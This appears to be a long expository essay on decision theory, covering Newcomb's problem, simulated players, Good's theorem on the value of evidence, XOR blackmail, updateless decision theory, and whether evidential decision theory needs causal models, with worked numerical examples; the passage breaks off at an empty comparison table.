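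Suppose the predictor can simulate people well. Functionalists about the mind hold that anything that works as a mind does is conscious, so on their view the simulation is a conscious being that believes it is the player. Someone deciding which boxes to take therefore can't tell whether she is the real player or the simulation. If she is the simulation, the predictor hasn't filled the box yet and will put in the million only if she takes one box.

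Her choice now has different effects depending on who she is. If she is real, taking one box instead of two costs the real player $1,000. If she is the simulation, it gains the real player $1,000,000. With a credence of one half for each, the expected gain under CDT is

0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 499,500,

so CDT recommends one box. So does EDT, where the advantage of one box is 999,000R, or about 998,900 at 99.99% accuracy. The EDT figure is about twice as large because it includes what her choice indicates about the other version of her, who will almost certainly choose the same way.

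This argument assumes that the simulation cares about the real player's winnings. A selfish simulation would gain nothing either way, so a selfish player should choose as if she were real, which under CDT again means taking both boxes. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for her to have no sympathy for someone with nearly identical thoughts, especially since she might be that person. He accepts that one might refuse to call this Newcomb's problem, since the player can't be sure that the boxes were filled before she chose. He would then say that Newcomb's problem can't have a nearly perfect predictor.

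If the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, players do best to randomise, taking one box with a probability of about 99.98%, which gains them eight cents over always taking one box. Neal mentions this case because it shows that the real and simulated players needn't make the same choice, as some arguments for one-boxing seem to assume.

David Lewis wrote in 1979 that making a replica of someone was the best conceivable way to predict them, but he still thought it rational to take the thousand "no matter how reliable the predictive process may be". Price quotes this remark and proposes a compromise similar to Neal's, though for a different reason. He recommends one box in the most "supernatural" versions of the problem and sides with causal decision theorists in realistic ones. Price holds that causal beliefs are by definition what should guide an agent's conditional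 credences, so a predictor that defied ordinary explanation would be a case of strange causation. Neal's argument requires only ordinary causation and a player who is unsure which of two beings she is.

### How likely is she to be the simulation?

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, had already used the simulation argument to warn about fantastic thought experiments. Two-boxers imagine a friend who looks into the opaque box. If the player is a simulation, that friend may not exist, and a friend who understood the situation would advise taking one box.

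The same paper proposes full non-indexical conditioning, a method for agents who are unsure which observer they are. The agent conditions on everything she remembers, however trivial, but only as the information that somebody with exactly these memories exists. She leaves out the "indexical" information that she is that observer. Under rival methods, an agent reasons as if she were a random draw from some reference class of observers, so the answer depends on the class.

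Neal illustrates the method with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely beforehand. Every subject tosses a coin three times, and one of them gets heads, tails, tails. If she conditions only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, her probability that there are 20 subjects is 6.9%, and her probability that she is the only one is 0.9%. But she remembers far more than three tosses. Let ε be the tiny chance that a given subject would have all her memories, including those of the tosses. The chance that one of n subjects would have them is then almost exactly nε, so the probability of n subjects is proportional to n. She should therefore give 20 subjects a probability of 9.5% and one subject 0.5%. She would reach the same result by reasoning that a larger experiment was more likely to recruit her.

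The method also applies to the simulated player. No simulation is perfect, so the real and simulated deliberations will differ in small details. Let ε now be the chance that the real deliberation contains exactly the player's current thoughts and sensations, and suppose the chance is the same for a good simulation. The probability that somebody has them is then about 2ε, and the simulation accounts for half of that. Her credence that she is simulated should therefore be one half, or three quarters if there are three simulations. Neal assumes these figures in the 2026 paper. An exact simulation would be harder to handle, because both beings would have these experiences and non-indexical evidence could not distinguish them. Neal recommends the method for cases where exact duplicates are unlikely.

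The same reasoning also covers a player who only suspects a simulation, a case that the 2026 paper sets aside. Suppose the predictor either runs one simulation or uses categories, and her initial credence in the simulation is s. Her exact experiences are twice as likely if there is a simulation, so her credence that she is simulated should be s/(1 + s). If she cares about the real player, CDT recommends one box when this credence is above 1/1,001, i.e. when s is above 0.1%. A follower of CDT with this concern should therefore take both boxes only if she is almost certain that there is no simulation.

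The record can help her judge whether the predictor is running good simulations. A predictor that has been right 99.99% of the time very probably is, while one that has been right 77% of the time probably isn't, though Neal notes that a careless assistant could spoil the results of a good simulation. So the predictor's past accuracy can change CDT's advice because it is evidence of how the predictor works, even though accuracy seems to have no place in CDT's formula.

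### Whether the problem hides two models

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the predictor's accuracy is beside the point. In their view, one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. Let y be the player's choice and g the predictor's guess. Their joint distribution can be factored in two ways:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g).

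A character called Fearful factors the joint distribution of the player's choice y and the predictor's guess g as P(g | y)P(y). The predictor's skill fixes P(g | y), and Fearful is free to set P(y). If the predictor is accurate, she does best by taking one box with probability 1. A character called Realist uses P(y | g)P(g) instead. The predictor sets P(g), and Realist is free to set P(y | g), but she has to choose the same distribution for y whatever g is, because she doesn't know the guess. Taking both boxes then earns her $1,000 more than taking one, for any P(g).

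Wolpert and Benford prove that the two games can't be combined. Suppose the guess is correct with probability α whichever choice she makes, where α is above one half, and let z be the probability that she takes both boxes. The joint probabilities are

| | Takes both | Takes one |
|---|---|---|
| Guess "both" | αz | (1 − α)(1 − z) |
| Guess "one" | (1 − α)z | α(1 − z) |

If her choice were independent of the guess, the ratio of the first column to the second would be the same in both rows. Unless z is 0 or 1, this requires α² = (1 − α)², so α must be one half. A player facing a predictor with any skill therefore can't have the freedom that Realist assumes. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question is ill-posed until someone says which game it describes, and that each game has a single correct answer.

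The proof works for any accuracy above one half, which is why they call accuracy irrelevant. But accuracy still affects what Fearful should do. For example, if the predictor is right 50.04% of the time, the two games are still incompatible, but Fearful should take both boxes.

Neal's main objection is that Realist's game leaves out the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of the problem. Two-boxers can accept that the guess depends probabilistically on the choice, as long as the choice doesn't cause the guess. Suppose z is one half and α is 90%. Followers of EDT and CDT can agree that P(million | one box) is 90%, that P(million | both boxes) is 10%, and that the unconditional probability of the million is 50%. Followers of EDT use the first two figures to decide, while followers of CDT use the third for both acts.

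Wolpert and Benford count it as an advantage that their analysis has no time variable and no concept of cause. Their analysis would be the same if the predictor watched the player choose and filled the boxes afterwards. But hardly anyone would take both boxes then, and CDT would recommend taking only one, because the player's choice would determine what went into the opaque box. The joint probabilities of y and g can be identical in the two cases, so a two-boxer who treats the cases differently must be relying on something other than those probabilities.

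## Problems in which using all the evidence leaves the agent worse off

Suppose the player in Newcomb's problem may look into the opaque box for free before she chooses. Under EDT, she should refuse, because she expects to do better without that evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the view that EDT's failures come from agents leaving out part of their evidence.

### Why more evidence should be better

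In 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated the principle of total evidence, that credences should reflect everything one knows. *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* (Suppes, 1966) explains the problem it was meant to solve. One table gives the chance that a man aged 50 to 60 will live another fifteen years, and another gives a lower chance for men aged 55 to 65. A man named Jones falls in both age groups. Carnap's principle rules out using either figure for him, because belonging to both groups means he is between 55 and 60.

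According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap counted the principle of total evidence as part of the methodology of induction. Suppes doubted that anyone needs it as a separate rule. A Bayesian who learns Jones's age replaces her old credences with new ones, so the probability based on a wider age range is no longer her credence.

In 1957 A. J. Ayer asked why a probability conditional on more evidence should be a better guide. A horse has one probability of winning given its jockey and another given everything known about the race. If probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, both figures are correct. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) describes how the statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a proof that free evidence never lowers expected utility. Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson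 had found similar arguments decades earlier. Good's theorem is about evidence an agent could gather, but he argued that it also covers the evidence she already has, which is the subject of Carnap's principle, because consulting one's own records is a free observation too.

### Good's theorem

An agent can choose an act a now, or first make an observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. The states of the world are S₁, S₂ and so on. For each act and each result, let

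g(a, k) = Σ P(Sᵢ and Eₖ) × U(a, Sᵢ), summed over the states.

If she chooses now, she must pick one act for all the results, so her expected utility is the largest value of Σ g(a, k), summed over k. If she looks first, she can pick the best act for each result. Her expected utility is then

Σ P(Eₖ) × max Σ P(Sᵢ | Eₖ) × U(a, Sᵢ) = Σ max g(a, k),

where each maximum is over the acts. Let a* be the best act without the observation. For every k, max g(a, k) is at least g(a*, k). Adding these up shows that looking first is at least as good as choosing now, and it is better unless a* remains a best act after every possible result.

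For example, suppose a drug cures 90% of type A patients and 30% of type B patients, half of each type recover without it, and the two types are equally common. A patient who doesn't know her type should take the drug, which gives her a 60% chance of recovery. If she takes a free test first, she will use the drug only if she is type A, and her chance of recovery is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%.

The proof relies on four assumptions:

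1. The observation costs nothing and changes neither the states nor the value of the acts. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and lights it to make sure.
2. The agent knows that she will condition on the result and then maximise expected utility.
3. The possible results exclude one another, and she learns exactly which one occurred.
4. The probabilities of the states and results do not depend on whether she looks or on what she does.

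The third assumption can fail in ordinary perception. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* describes an unmarked clock whose hand points to one of 60 positions. A glance rules out every position except the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand points to 53, the remaining positions are 52, 53 and 54, so the observer becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even. She will then pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the number is even, and she will lose. At every position, a glance makes her two-thirds confident of the wrong answer about whether the number is odd or even, so she should not look. Without looking, she should not bet, because a 60-cent bet with a 50% chance of paying $1 loses 10 cents on average.

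### Refusing to look into the box

The fourth assumption fails when acts are evidence. Suppose the predictor is 95% accurate about everything the player does, including whether she accepts the offer to look. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, so the predictor has probably left the opaque box empty. Looking is worth only 51,000, the same as taking both boxes in the standard problem, while refusing to look and then taking one box is worth 950,000. Skyrms uses this case to show that Good's theorem fails for EDT.

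Schwarz shows in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the proof fails for EDT here because it requires P(Eₖ | choose now and do a) to equal P(Eₖ | look) for every act and result. The chance of a full box is 95% if the player takes one box without looking, but 5% if she looks. If she is confident that she will refuse to look and will take one box, she is about 95% confident that the million is there. If she put that credence into Good's formula, she would assign looking a value of 951,000, even though people who look usually find the box empty.

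CDT recommends taking both boxes whether or not the agent looks, so its followers have no reason to refuse to look. But Schwarz shows that CDT's followers can also have reason to avoid free information. Suppose a predictor has put $1 in a black box if it forecast that the player would check whether it is raining, and $2 in a white box if it forecast that she wouldn't. She considers the two forecasts equally likely. If she doesn't check, she will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If she checks, she will become confident that the predictor foresaw this and take the black box. By her present credences, the black box is worth only 50 cents, so under CDT she should not check.

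### Paying to dilute bad news

Isaacs and Levinstein think that refusing to look into the box is troublesome for EDT but serves a purpose. The player regards taking both boxes as the worse choice, and refusing stops her later self from making it. They therefore describe a case called Torture, in which no later choice depends on the information.

John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First he spends two rounds in a cell, and a light flashes in each round. If the coin landed tails, each flash is red with probability 90% and green otherwise; if it landed heads, the probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to guarantee that any later flash is red. His captors then erase his memory. John now sees red. He doesn't know which round it is, but he is certain that he chooses the same way every time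 he sees red.

The effect of paying is easiest to see with 2,000 prisoners like John, half of whom face torture.

| | Red flashes seen by those facing torture | Red flashes seen by those going free | Share seen by those facing torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| Everybody pays | 1,890 | 290 | 86.7% |

Paying adds 90 red flashes to each group, which makes a red flash a weaker sign of torture, but 1,000 prisoners are tortured either way. John's credence that he will be tortured is 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't. The payments cost him $2 at most, so EDT recommends paying if he would give more than about $61 to avoid torture.

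Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that EDT recommends managing the news, as Lewis charged. CDT and Functional Decision Theory both recommend keeping the dollar. Followers of EDT also can't reply, as one-boxers do, that they end up richer. Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to someone with migraines whose warning service offers, for a fee, to add false alarms. EDT would not recommend buying future false alarms, since they prevent no headaches. But on the day of a warning, learning that one had bought them earlier would be good news. Similarly, John pays now because paying is evidence that he may have paid before.

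One objection draws on the view, held by some philosophers, that seeing red now tells John only that he sees red at least once. If so, his credence in torture would be 83.9% whether or not he pays, and EDT would recommend keeping the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein answer by adding a second coin toss that makes one flash bright and the other dim. No two flashes then look alike, so the figures of 86.7% and 90% follow even on that view. They also replace the two rounds with twins who are sure to choose alike, for readers who consider memory loss a failure of rationality.

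Ahmed argues that a truly ostrich-like theory would recommend taking a pill that makes one believe all is well, and that EDT does not recommend this. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill but still think that paying is foolish. They grant that requiring decisions to be ratifiable would probably change the verdict, but they reject the requirement because it sometimes forbids every option.

They also say that the tickle defence can't help, because what matters is what John actually chooses. This is right as long as he is certain that he always makes the same choice. If he thought he might depart from his habit just once, he could already infer from the habit most of what he could infer from his present choice, and the 3.3-point gap would shrink. The case against EDT is strong, but it depends on an unusually tight link between John's choices.

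### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares analyse another variant, in which the player can see into both boxes from the start. The predictor is 99% accurate. It puts the million in the large box if it predicts that she would take only that box after seeing the money in it.

Under both EDT and CDT, a player who sees the million takes both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. Her choice gives her no evidence about the contents, because she already knows them. An accurate predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty, so followers of both rules usually get $1,000.

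Before she sees anything, her prospects depend on what she would do if the box were full. Suppose that she would take both boxes if it were empty. Her expected winnings are then

one box if full: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

both boxes if full: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

If the predictor were the same but the box were opaque, a follower of EDT would take one box and expect $990,000, so seeing inside costs her about $979,000 on average.

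### A letter about termites

The XOR blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein devised in 2015, gives EDT more trouble, because CDT gets it right. ("XOR" means "exactly one of the two".) A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. It sends the letter only if she has termites or will pay, but not both. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

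Assume that the predictor is never wrong. If she pays, she has no termites, and if she refuses, she has them:

pay: −1,000

refuse: −1,000,000.

EDT recommends paying. CDT uses the same credence p that she has termites for both acts. Paying is then worth −1,000 − 1,000,000p and refusing is worth −1,000,000p, so CDT recommends refusing.

Suppose that 100 in every 10,000 houses have termites. The table compares homeowners who would pay with homeowners who would refuse.

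| What all 10,000 would do | Infested houses | Letters sent | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 100 | 9,900, to houses without termites | $10,990 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100, to houses with termites | $10,000 |

Paying does not protect anyone's house. The predictor can collect money only from people who would pay, so they lose $990 more on average than people who would not.

The homeowner has conditioned on the letter, the rumour and the predictor's honesty, and has not used a frequency from anyone else's case. A different model of how she chooses would not help her, because the letter and her refusing to pay would together entail that she has termites, however the refusal came about. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she pays even with perfect self-knowledge, and even if she knows that she is going to pay, so neither the tickle defence nor ratification stops her from paying. Better modelling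 therefore does not answer every objection to EDT.

The result also holds for an imperfect predictor. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, whether she pays or refuses, and the prior chance of termites is 1%, her credence in termites is about 0.05% if she pays and 16% if she refuses. Paying then has an expected value of about −1,500, and refusing about −161,000.

She would refuse if her credence that she will pay were exactly zero, since she could not then condition on paying. Yudkowsky and Soares cite James Joyce's reply to this kind of defence, which is that EDT is not functioning as a theory of choice if it works only after somebody else has identified the best act and convinced the agent that she will perform it.

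A follower of EDT can still point out that, among people who have received the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. One-boxers make the same argument from past winnings, and it is correct about recipients. Whether it justifies paying depends on whether she should compare herself with other recipients or with everyone who might have received the letter.

### Choosing a policy before the observation

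Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, makes the second comparison. The agent evaluates policies by a prior that does not include her observation, and then performs whatever act the best policy prescribes for what she has seen. In its evidential form, the rule is to choose the policy π with the highest value of

Σ P(x | π) × Σ P(o | x, π) × U(o),

where the outer sum runs over the observations x she might make and the inner sum over outcomes o. Ordinary EDT uses only the inner sum, for the x she has actually observed, and conditions on an act instead of a policy.

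Under this rule, the agent leaves the thousand on seeing the million, because that policy yields $990,010 on average rather than $11,000. The agent also refuses the blackmail, because the average loss is $10,000 rather than $10,990. John keeps his dollar, because before the first flash his chance of torture is 50% under either policy. All three results assume that the policy is not evidence of termites or of how the coin landed. Where a policy is evidence of something harmful, as in the parasite example, the evidential version of the rule can still mislead.

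Ahmed and Salow's replacement for Good's theorem suggests why policies help. They hold that a rational agent will make her act depend on the answer to a question whenever she can do so freely. She can then choose any policy linking acts to answers, including one that ignores the answer. Looking at the answer usually leaves all these policies open to her. But a follower of EDT who looks into Newcomb's opaque box loses the policy "one box whatever I see", because she knows she won't carry it out.

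The updateless agent gives up the freedom to act on her current credences. In a case called counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100, and on heads it gives her $10,000, but only if it forecasts that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. An updateless agent therefore pays the $100 even after learning that the coin landed tails, when she knows that she will get nothing for it. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a published conversation among researchers, Abram Demski uses this case to distinguish updatelessness from merely evaluating policies with one's current information.

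Demski also says that the basic difficulty is deciding which prior the agent should use and how much of her information she should ignore. In the transparent game, taking one box is better under a prior that includes the rules but not the sight of the million, while taking both is better if the prior includes that sight. Demski doubts that realistic agents have a single prior rather than a series of partly coherent states of belief.

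### The case for updating

Updating is easiest to defend in the transparent game. Once the player sees the million, she knows exactly what each choice pays, and refusing to use that knowledge costs her $1,000. Being a one-boxer protects her only against finding the box empty, and she can see that it isn't.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), a post on LessWrong, defends updating in a case where it leads to a certain loss. Scientists will wake a woman called Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, without letting her remember an earlier waking. Before the experiment, she can take a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. At each waking, she can take another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. (These amounts fill in the general formula in the post.)

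The first bet is worth $1.50 on average. On waking, Beauty may assign tails a probability of two thirds because it produces twice as many wakings. Under EDT she also expects to choose the same way at both wakings, so accepting the second bet would win her $12 in total if the coin landed tails. The second bet is then worth (2/3) × 12 − (1/3) × 19, or about $1.67, and she takes it. If the coin lands heads, she wins $17 and loses $19, and if it lands tails, she loses $14 and wins $12, so she loses $2 overall in either case.

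The post replies that EDT ranks the acts available to the agent. If Beauty can commit herself before the experiment, EDT recommends committing to the first bet only, which avoids the guaranteed loss. If she can't, on waking she faces a single bet that she has good reason to think favourable, and the guaranteed loss from taking both bets doesn't show that taking this one is a mistake. The post applies the same reasoning to counterfactual mugging: an agent should commit to paying if she gets the chance beforehand, but should not pay if she first meets the problem after the coin has landed.

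The two sides therefore start from different premises about how to judge a choice. Defenders of updating hold that we should use the agent's credences when she chooses and compare only the acts open to her then. Defenders of updateless choice hold that we should judge the choice as part of a policy, by the policy's expected utility before the observation. The post treats the second premise as a fundamental principle that its author doesn't share but can't show to be wrong.

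Comparing winnings doesn't settle the matter, because the group to compare depends on which premise one accepts. Players who see the million and take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who see it and leave the thousand behind. But when all players are counted, those who would leave the thousand behind average $979,010 more than those who would take it.

EDT and CDT agree if the player can bind herself before the predictor makes its forecast. Both recommend a binding promise to take one box, and she should be willing to pay up to $979,010 for it. If the offer comes after the predictor has filled the boxes but before she sees them, EDT still recommends the promise if the predictor could foresee whether she would make it. CDT does not, because the promise can no longer affect what is in the box.

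## Whether the model brings causation back in

In the medical examples, unlike in the late promise case, a follower of EDT with a good generative model chose the same treatments as a follower of CDT. Critics reply that she did so only by borrowing causal theory. Judea Pearl, whom Mlodozeniec and colleagues quote, holds that nobody can answer causal questions "without snapping out of statistical vocabulary". Shpitser, who set the four medical problems, made the same charge against EDT. Shpitser argued that even the word "confounder" is causal, so anyone who says that conditioning works when there are no confounders has already gone beyond probability theory.

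Shpitser borrowed a comparison from Pearl. A complete description of how a cup reflects light is enough to draw it from any angle, but not to draw what it would look like after someone smashed it. Similarly, a distribution over what people did and what happened to them doesn't determine what would happen if someone changed how they act.

### Two models that fit the same records

Suppose a survey of 1,000 people records who takes a daily walk and who sleeps well.

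| | Sleep well | Sleep badly |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 300 | 100 |
| Do not walk | 200 | 400 |

In one model, walking improves sleep. Forty percent of people walk, and 75% of walkers and a third of non-walkers sleep well. In another, good sleep gives people the energy to walk. Half of people sleep well, and 60% of good sleepers and 20% of bad sleepers walk. Both models imply that 30% of people walk and sleep well (0.4 × 0.75 and 0.5 × 0.6), and they also agree on the shares for the other three combinations of walking and sleep. Each has three parameters, so neither is simpler.

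Now suppose someone assigns a new person to walk or not, without regard to how she sleeps. The models give her different chances of sleeping well:

| Model | If assigned to walk | If assigned not to walk |
|---|---|---|
| Walking improves sleep | 75% | 33% |
| Good sleep leads to walking | 50% | 50% |

The two graphs are Markov equivalent, which means they imply the same conditional independencies. Mlodozeniec and colleagues explain that no test on the observed data can tell such graphs apart. A modeller can sometimes do so by making a further assumption about the form of the relationship, for example that the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise.

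One defender of EDT answered Shpitser by treating the graph as another unknown to average over. Suppose an agent gives each model half her credence, and her priors make the records equally probable under both. Her credence that she would sleep well is then 62.5% if she is assigned to walk and 41.7% if she is not. She can act on these figures, but the even split between the models comes entirely from her prior.

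### What "statistical" covers

Mlodozeniec and colleagues accept that the survey's distribution doesn't determine the effect of walking. They reply with a twin model, like the one they used for aspirin, that covers the new person's assigned walk and her sleep as well as the survey. If walking improves sleep, her sleep depends on her walk through the same parameters as in the survey. If good sleep leads to walking, her chance of sleeping well is the overall rate in the survey, whatever she is assigned. The two cases give ordinary probability distributions that are the same for the survey but different for the new person, and neither needs the symbol do(a).

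On this account, the dispute is largely about the word "statistical". Pearl took statistics to be the study of a single, unchanging distribution, and wrote that he would be content to be remembered only for separating statistics from causal analysis. Mlodozeniec and colleagues object that statisticians have long studied changing distributions, for instance when they apply a model fitted to one population to another. They prefer Pearl's later contrast between causal concepts and "associational" ones, which can be defined from the distribution of the observed variables alone. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who has criticised Pearl for complicating statistical problems with causal structure, agrees that data alone cannot solve causal problems.

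Other researchers have claimed that probability theory cannot express counterfactual questions, such as how long a friend's headache would have lasted if she had taken more aspirin. Mlodozeniec and colleagues answer the aspirin question with a model in which the actual and imagined headaches are equally severe. The usual causal definition also holds every other source of variation fixed. Under that definition, if her headache lasted four hours and duration is inversely proportional to dose, it would have lasted exactly two hours with a double dose. This is too strict if some of the variation comes from how much active ingredient each tablet contains, since she would have taken different tablets. A joint distribution lets the modeller choose what the two cases share, but the modeller cannot tell from the survey which choice is right.

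### Notation, assumptions and the decision rule

The charge that the model borrows causal ideas combines three questions: whether an agent needs causal notation, whether she needs causal assumptions, and whether her decision rule has to mention causes.

Separate variables for the new case express everything that do(a) does, so the notation isn't necessary. Ordinary probability is sometimes more convenient. For example, suppose a gambler rolls a die and draws that many cards. If the die has no highest number, a graph of the game needs infinitely many nodes for the cards, but a short computer program can describe the game. Mlodozeniec and colleagues still consider causal notation a useful shorthand.

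She needs the assumptions. One equation makes the new person's sleep depend on her walk as it did in the survey. It contains no causal words, but the usual reason for believing it is that walking affects sleep. Mlodozeniec and colleagues credit Pearl with the lesson that no universal method can derive the distribution under intervention from the observed one. Shpitser is therefore right that a follower of EDT needs the kind of information a causal graph contains, though a follower of CDT needs it too.

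But needing causal assumptions does not commit her to a causal decision rule. A defender of EDT told Shpitser that equating the causal calculus with CDT was like forbidding followers of EDT to use Pythagoras's theorem because they don't follow "Pythagorean Decision Theory". A scientist can use causal analysis to find out whether a drug prevents cancer without assigning any utilities or choosing anything. Similarly, a player in Newcomb's problem can believe that her choice has no effect on the opaque box and still follow a rule that doesn't mention causes, weighting the million by its probability given her choice.

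### What a causal graph saves

Another, more practical argument for causal graphs is that they need fewer parameters and less data. An unrestricted distribution over n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ − 1 probabilities to estimate. In a graph, each variable needs only one probability for each combination of values of its direct causes.

| Model of ten yes-or-no variables | Probabilities to estimate |
|---|---|
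| Unrestricted | 1,023 |
| Each variable depends on the two before it | 35 |
| Each variable depends on the one before it | 19 |

With 10,000 records, the unrestricted model has about ten for each of the 1,024 possible combinations of values. In the model with 19 probabilities, most estimates can use thousands of records.

The graph needs fewer probabilities because of assumptions about independence, which need not be causal. Reversing every arrow in the chain of ten variables would give a graph that still has 19 probabilities and fits the same data. A graph that links every pair of variables needs as many probabilities as an unrestricted model, which for the 850 patients is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7.

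Causal knowledge helps a modeller find a simple graph. Suppose five independent binary causes influence one binary effect. The graph needs 5 + 32 = 37 probabilities if the modeller lists the causes first, but generally all 63 if she lists the effect first, because causes that are independent in the population become correlated among people with the same effect.

The saving is much larger for interventions. Setting any one of the ten variables to "yes" or "no" gives 20 possible interventions. Each leaves nine variables free, so an unrestricted model would need 20 × 511 = 10,220 more probabilities. If the arrows in the chain are causal, the original 19 are enough, because each intervention replaces only one factor. This is a strong reason to think about causes when building a model, but not a reason to prefer CDT, because a follower of EDT can share parameters between the records and her own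 case in the same way.

### A computer that is best left alone

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that EDT cannot represent some ordinary reasoning, even in cases that have nothing to do with Newcomb's problem. A woman's computer occasionally freezes. There is no repair shop nearby, and she doesn't know how to fix it. She should leave it alone, and she can work this out without exact probabilities, from two claims:

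1. Leaving the computer alone won't change the probability that it works.
2. Tinkering with it will lower that probability.

Vassend illustrates the claims with a mechanism that works only when two parts are in the same state. Suppose the first part is equally likely to be in either state, and the second normally matches it 90% of the time. If left alone, the mechanism works 90% of the time. If the second part is forced into either state, it no longer follows the first, and the mechanism works 50% of the time.

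The argument against EDT then has three steps:

1. EDT has to express an act's influence by comparing conditional and unconditional credences. The claims become P(works | leave alone) = P(works) and, for every way of tinkering, P(works | tinker) < P(works).
2. A rational agent's unconditional credence must equal some weighted average of her credences given each act, even if she assigns no probabilities to her own acts.
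3. An average cannot equal one of its components and exceed all the others, so the claims contradict each other.

CDT avoids the contradiction because leaving the mechanism alone keeps its original distribution, while tinkering replaces that distribution with another.

The last step of the argument needs a qualification, because the two claims contradict each other only if the agent thinks she might tinker with the computer. If she is certain that she will leave it alone, both claims can hold, since an average equals its largest component when that component has all the weight, and Vassend allows conditional probabilities for acts of probability zero. If she instead gives tinkering a 20% chance, her credence that the mechanism will work is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. That credence rises to 90% conditional on her leaving the computer alone and falls to 50% conditional on her tinkering. EDT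 then gives the right advice, but the first claim is false.

Vassend anticipates this reply and sees a drawback. If the computer has malfunctioned about once every three weeks, it seems natural for its owner to be two-thirds confident that it will get through the next week. Under EDT, she can't just adopt that figure, because her credence also depends on how likely she is to tinker. But the figure comes from weeks in which nobody tinkered, so it is her credence given that she leaves the computer alone. EDT requires only that this be higher than her credence given that she tinkers, and she can make that comparison without exact figures. It is also reasonable for her to be less confident overall if she might break the computer.

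Vassend has a stronger point about what counts as EDT. If its followers could choose their conditional probabilities freely, they could set P(cancer | smoke) equal to P(cancer | do(smoke)), and EDT would hardly differ from causal decision theory. EDT therefore needs some limit on how an agent may justify her probabilities. The requirement of total evidence is one such limit, because it makes her use what she believes about how her own act comes about, even when the result is unwelcome. A woman who thinks the lesion influences her choice as it influenced other people's cannot stipulate that her choice is independent of the lesion.

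### Agreement through deliberation

Huttegger's model of deliberation makes EDT agree with CDT on Newcomb's problem without a causal premise, because the player's growing self-knowledge removes the correlation between her choice and the forecast. If her credence that the opaque box holds the million starts at 90% given one-boxing and 10% given two-boxing, one-boxing is worth 900,000 and two-boxing 101,000. When the credences reach 50.05% and 49.95%, each choice is worth 500,500. When both reach 50%, two-boxing is worth 1,000 more. They both end at 50% only because of the assumption that they always add up to 100%. When Huttegger lets them vary separately, the player can end up certain that the opaque box is empty.

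Huttegger compares the result with Frank Ramsey's thesis that an agent's present choice is never evidence for her about the past. If Ramsey was right, EDT would always recommend two boxes when the predictor has already filled them. Huttegger claims this only for a player who sees herself as acting with integrity. A follower of CDT who doesn't see herself that way takes both boxes without believing that her reasons alone determine her choice, so she "may choose correctly for the wrong reasons".

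### Causal beliefs as advice to an agent

Price holds that causal beliefs are by definition a guide to an agent's conditional credences, extending David Lewis's view that chance is by definition a guide to credence. For Price, B depends causally on A if an expert deciding whether to bring about A would take P(B | A) to differ from P(B). On this view, a follower of EDT who consults a causal graph is getting expert advice about the probabilities that EDT requires, not borrowing from a rival theory.

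One of Price's arguments for this proposal concerns a free bet on a fair coin. A winning bet pays $100 on heads and $50 on tails. A reliable informant with a crystal ball adds that the coin lands tails 99% of the time when the agent bets and half the time otherwise. A bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25 if the agent uses the coin's chances, but $1 and $49.50 if the agent uses the informant's figures. Lewis thought that credences should follow such information, which favours tails.

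Suppose the agent can also decline to bet. The informant's figure of 99% is conditional on her betting, while Lewis's version of CDT uses unconditional credences. Price takes these to be 50% each, so CDT recommends heads. It would be odd if the option of refusing a free bet changed which bet was better.

But the agent's unconditional credence in heads is 50% only if she is sure that she won't bet. If she is sure that she will, her credence is 1%, and CDT recommends tails as well. CDT recommends heads only if she thinks the chance that she will bet is below about 34%, and since the bet is free, she has good reason to expect to take it. The example is therefore a weaker objection to CDT than Price suggests.

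By Price's definition, if a player's choice really is evidence, for her, about what is in a box the predictor has already filled, then her choice also influences what is in it. Price lets readers keep the ordinary meaning of "cause" instead and treat such cases as exceptions, but recommends taking one box either way. The definition is therefore unlikely to persuade a two-boxer. It also leaves open how an expert would judge what her own act is evidence for, which is the problem of the choice model again.

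### Is EDT with a good model just CDT renamed?

In a passage that Price quotes, Lewis remarked that CDT's formula would become EDT's if it weighted causal hypotheses by credences conditional on the act. Followers of the two rules can therefore accept the same causal hypotheses and differ only in how they weight them. The table compares the advice of CDT, EDT, and EDT with imported frequencies in the cases discussed so far.

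| Case | EDT with imported frequencies | EDT with a generative model | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
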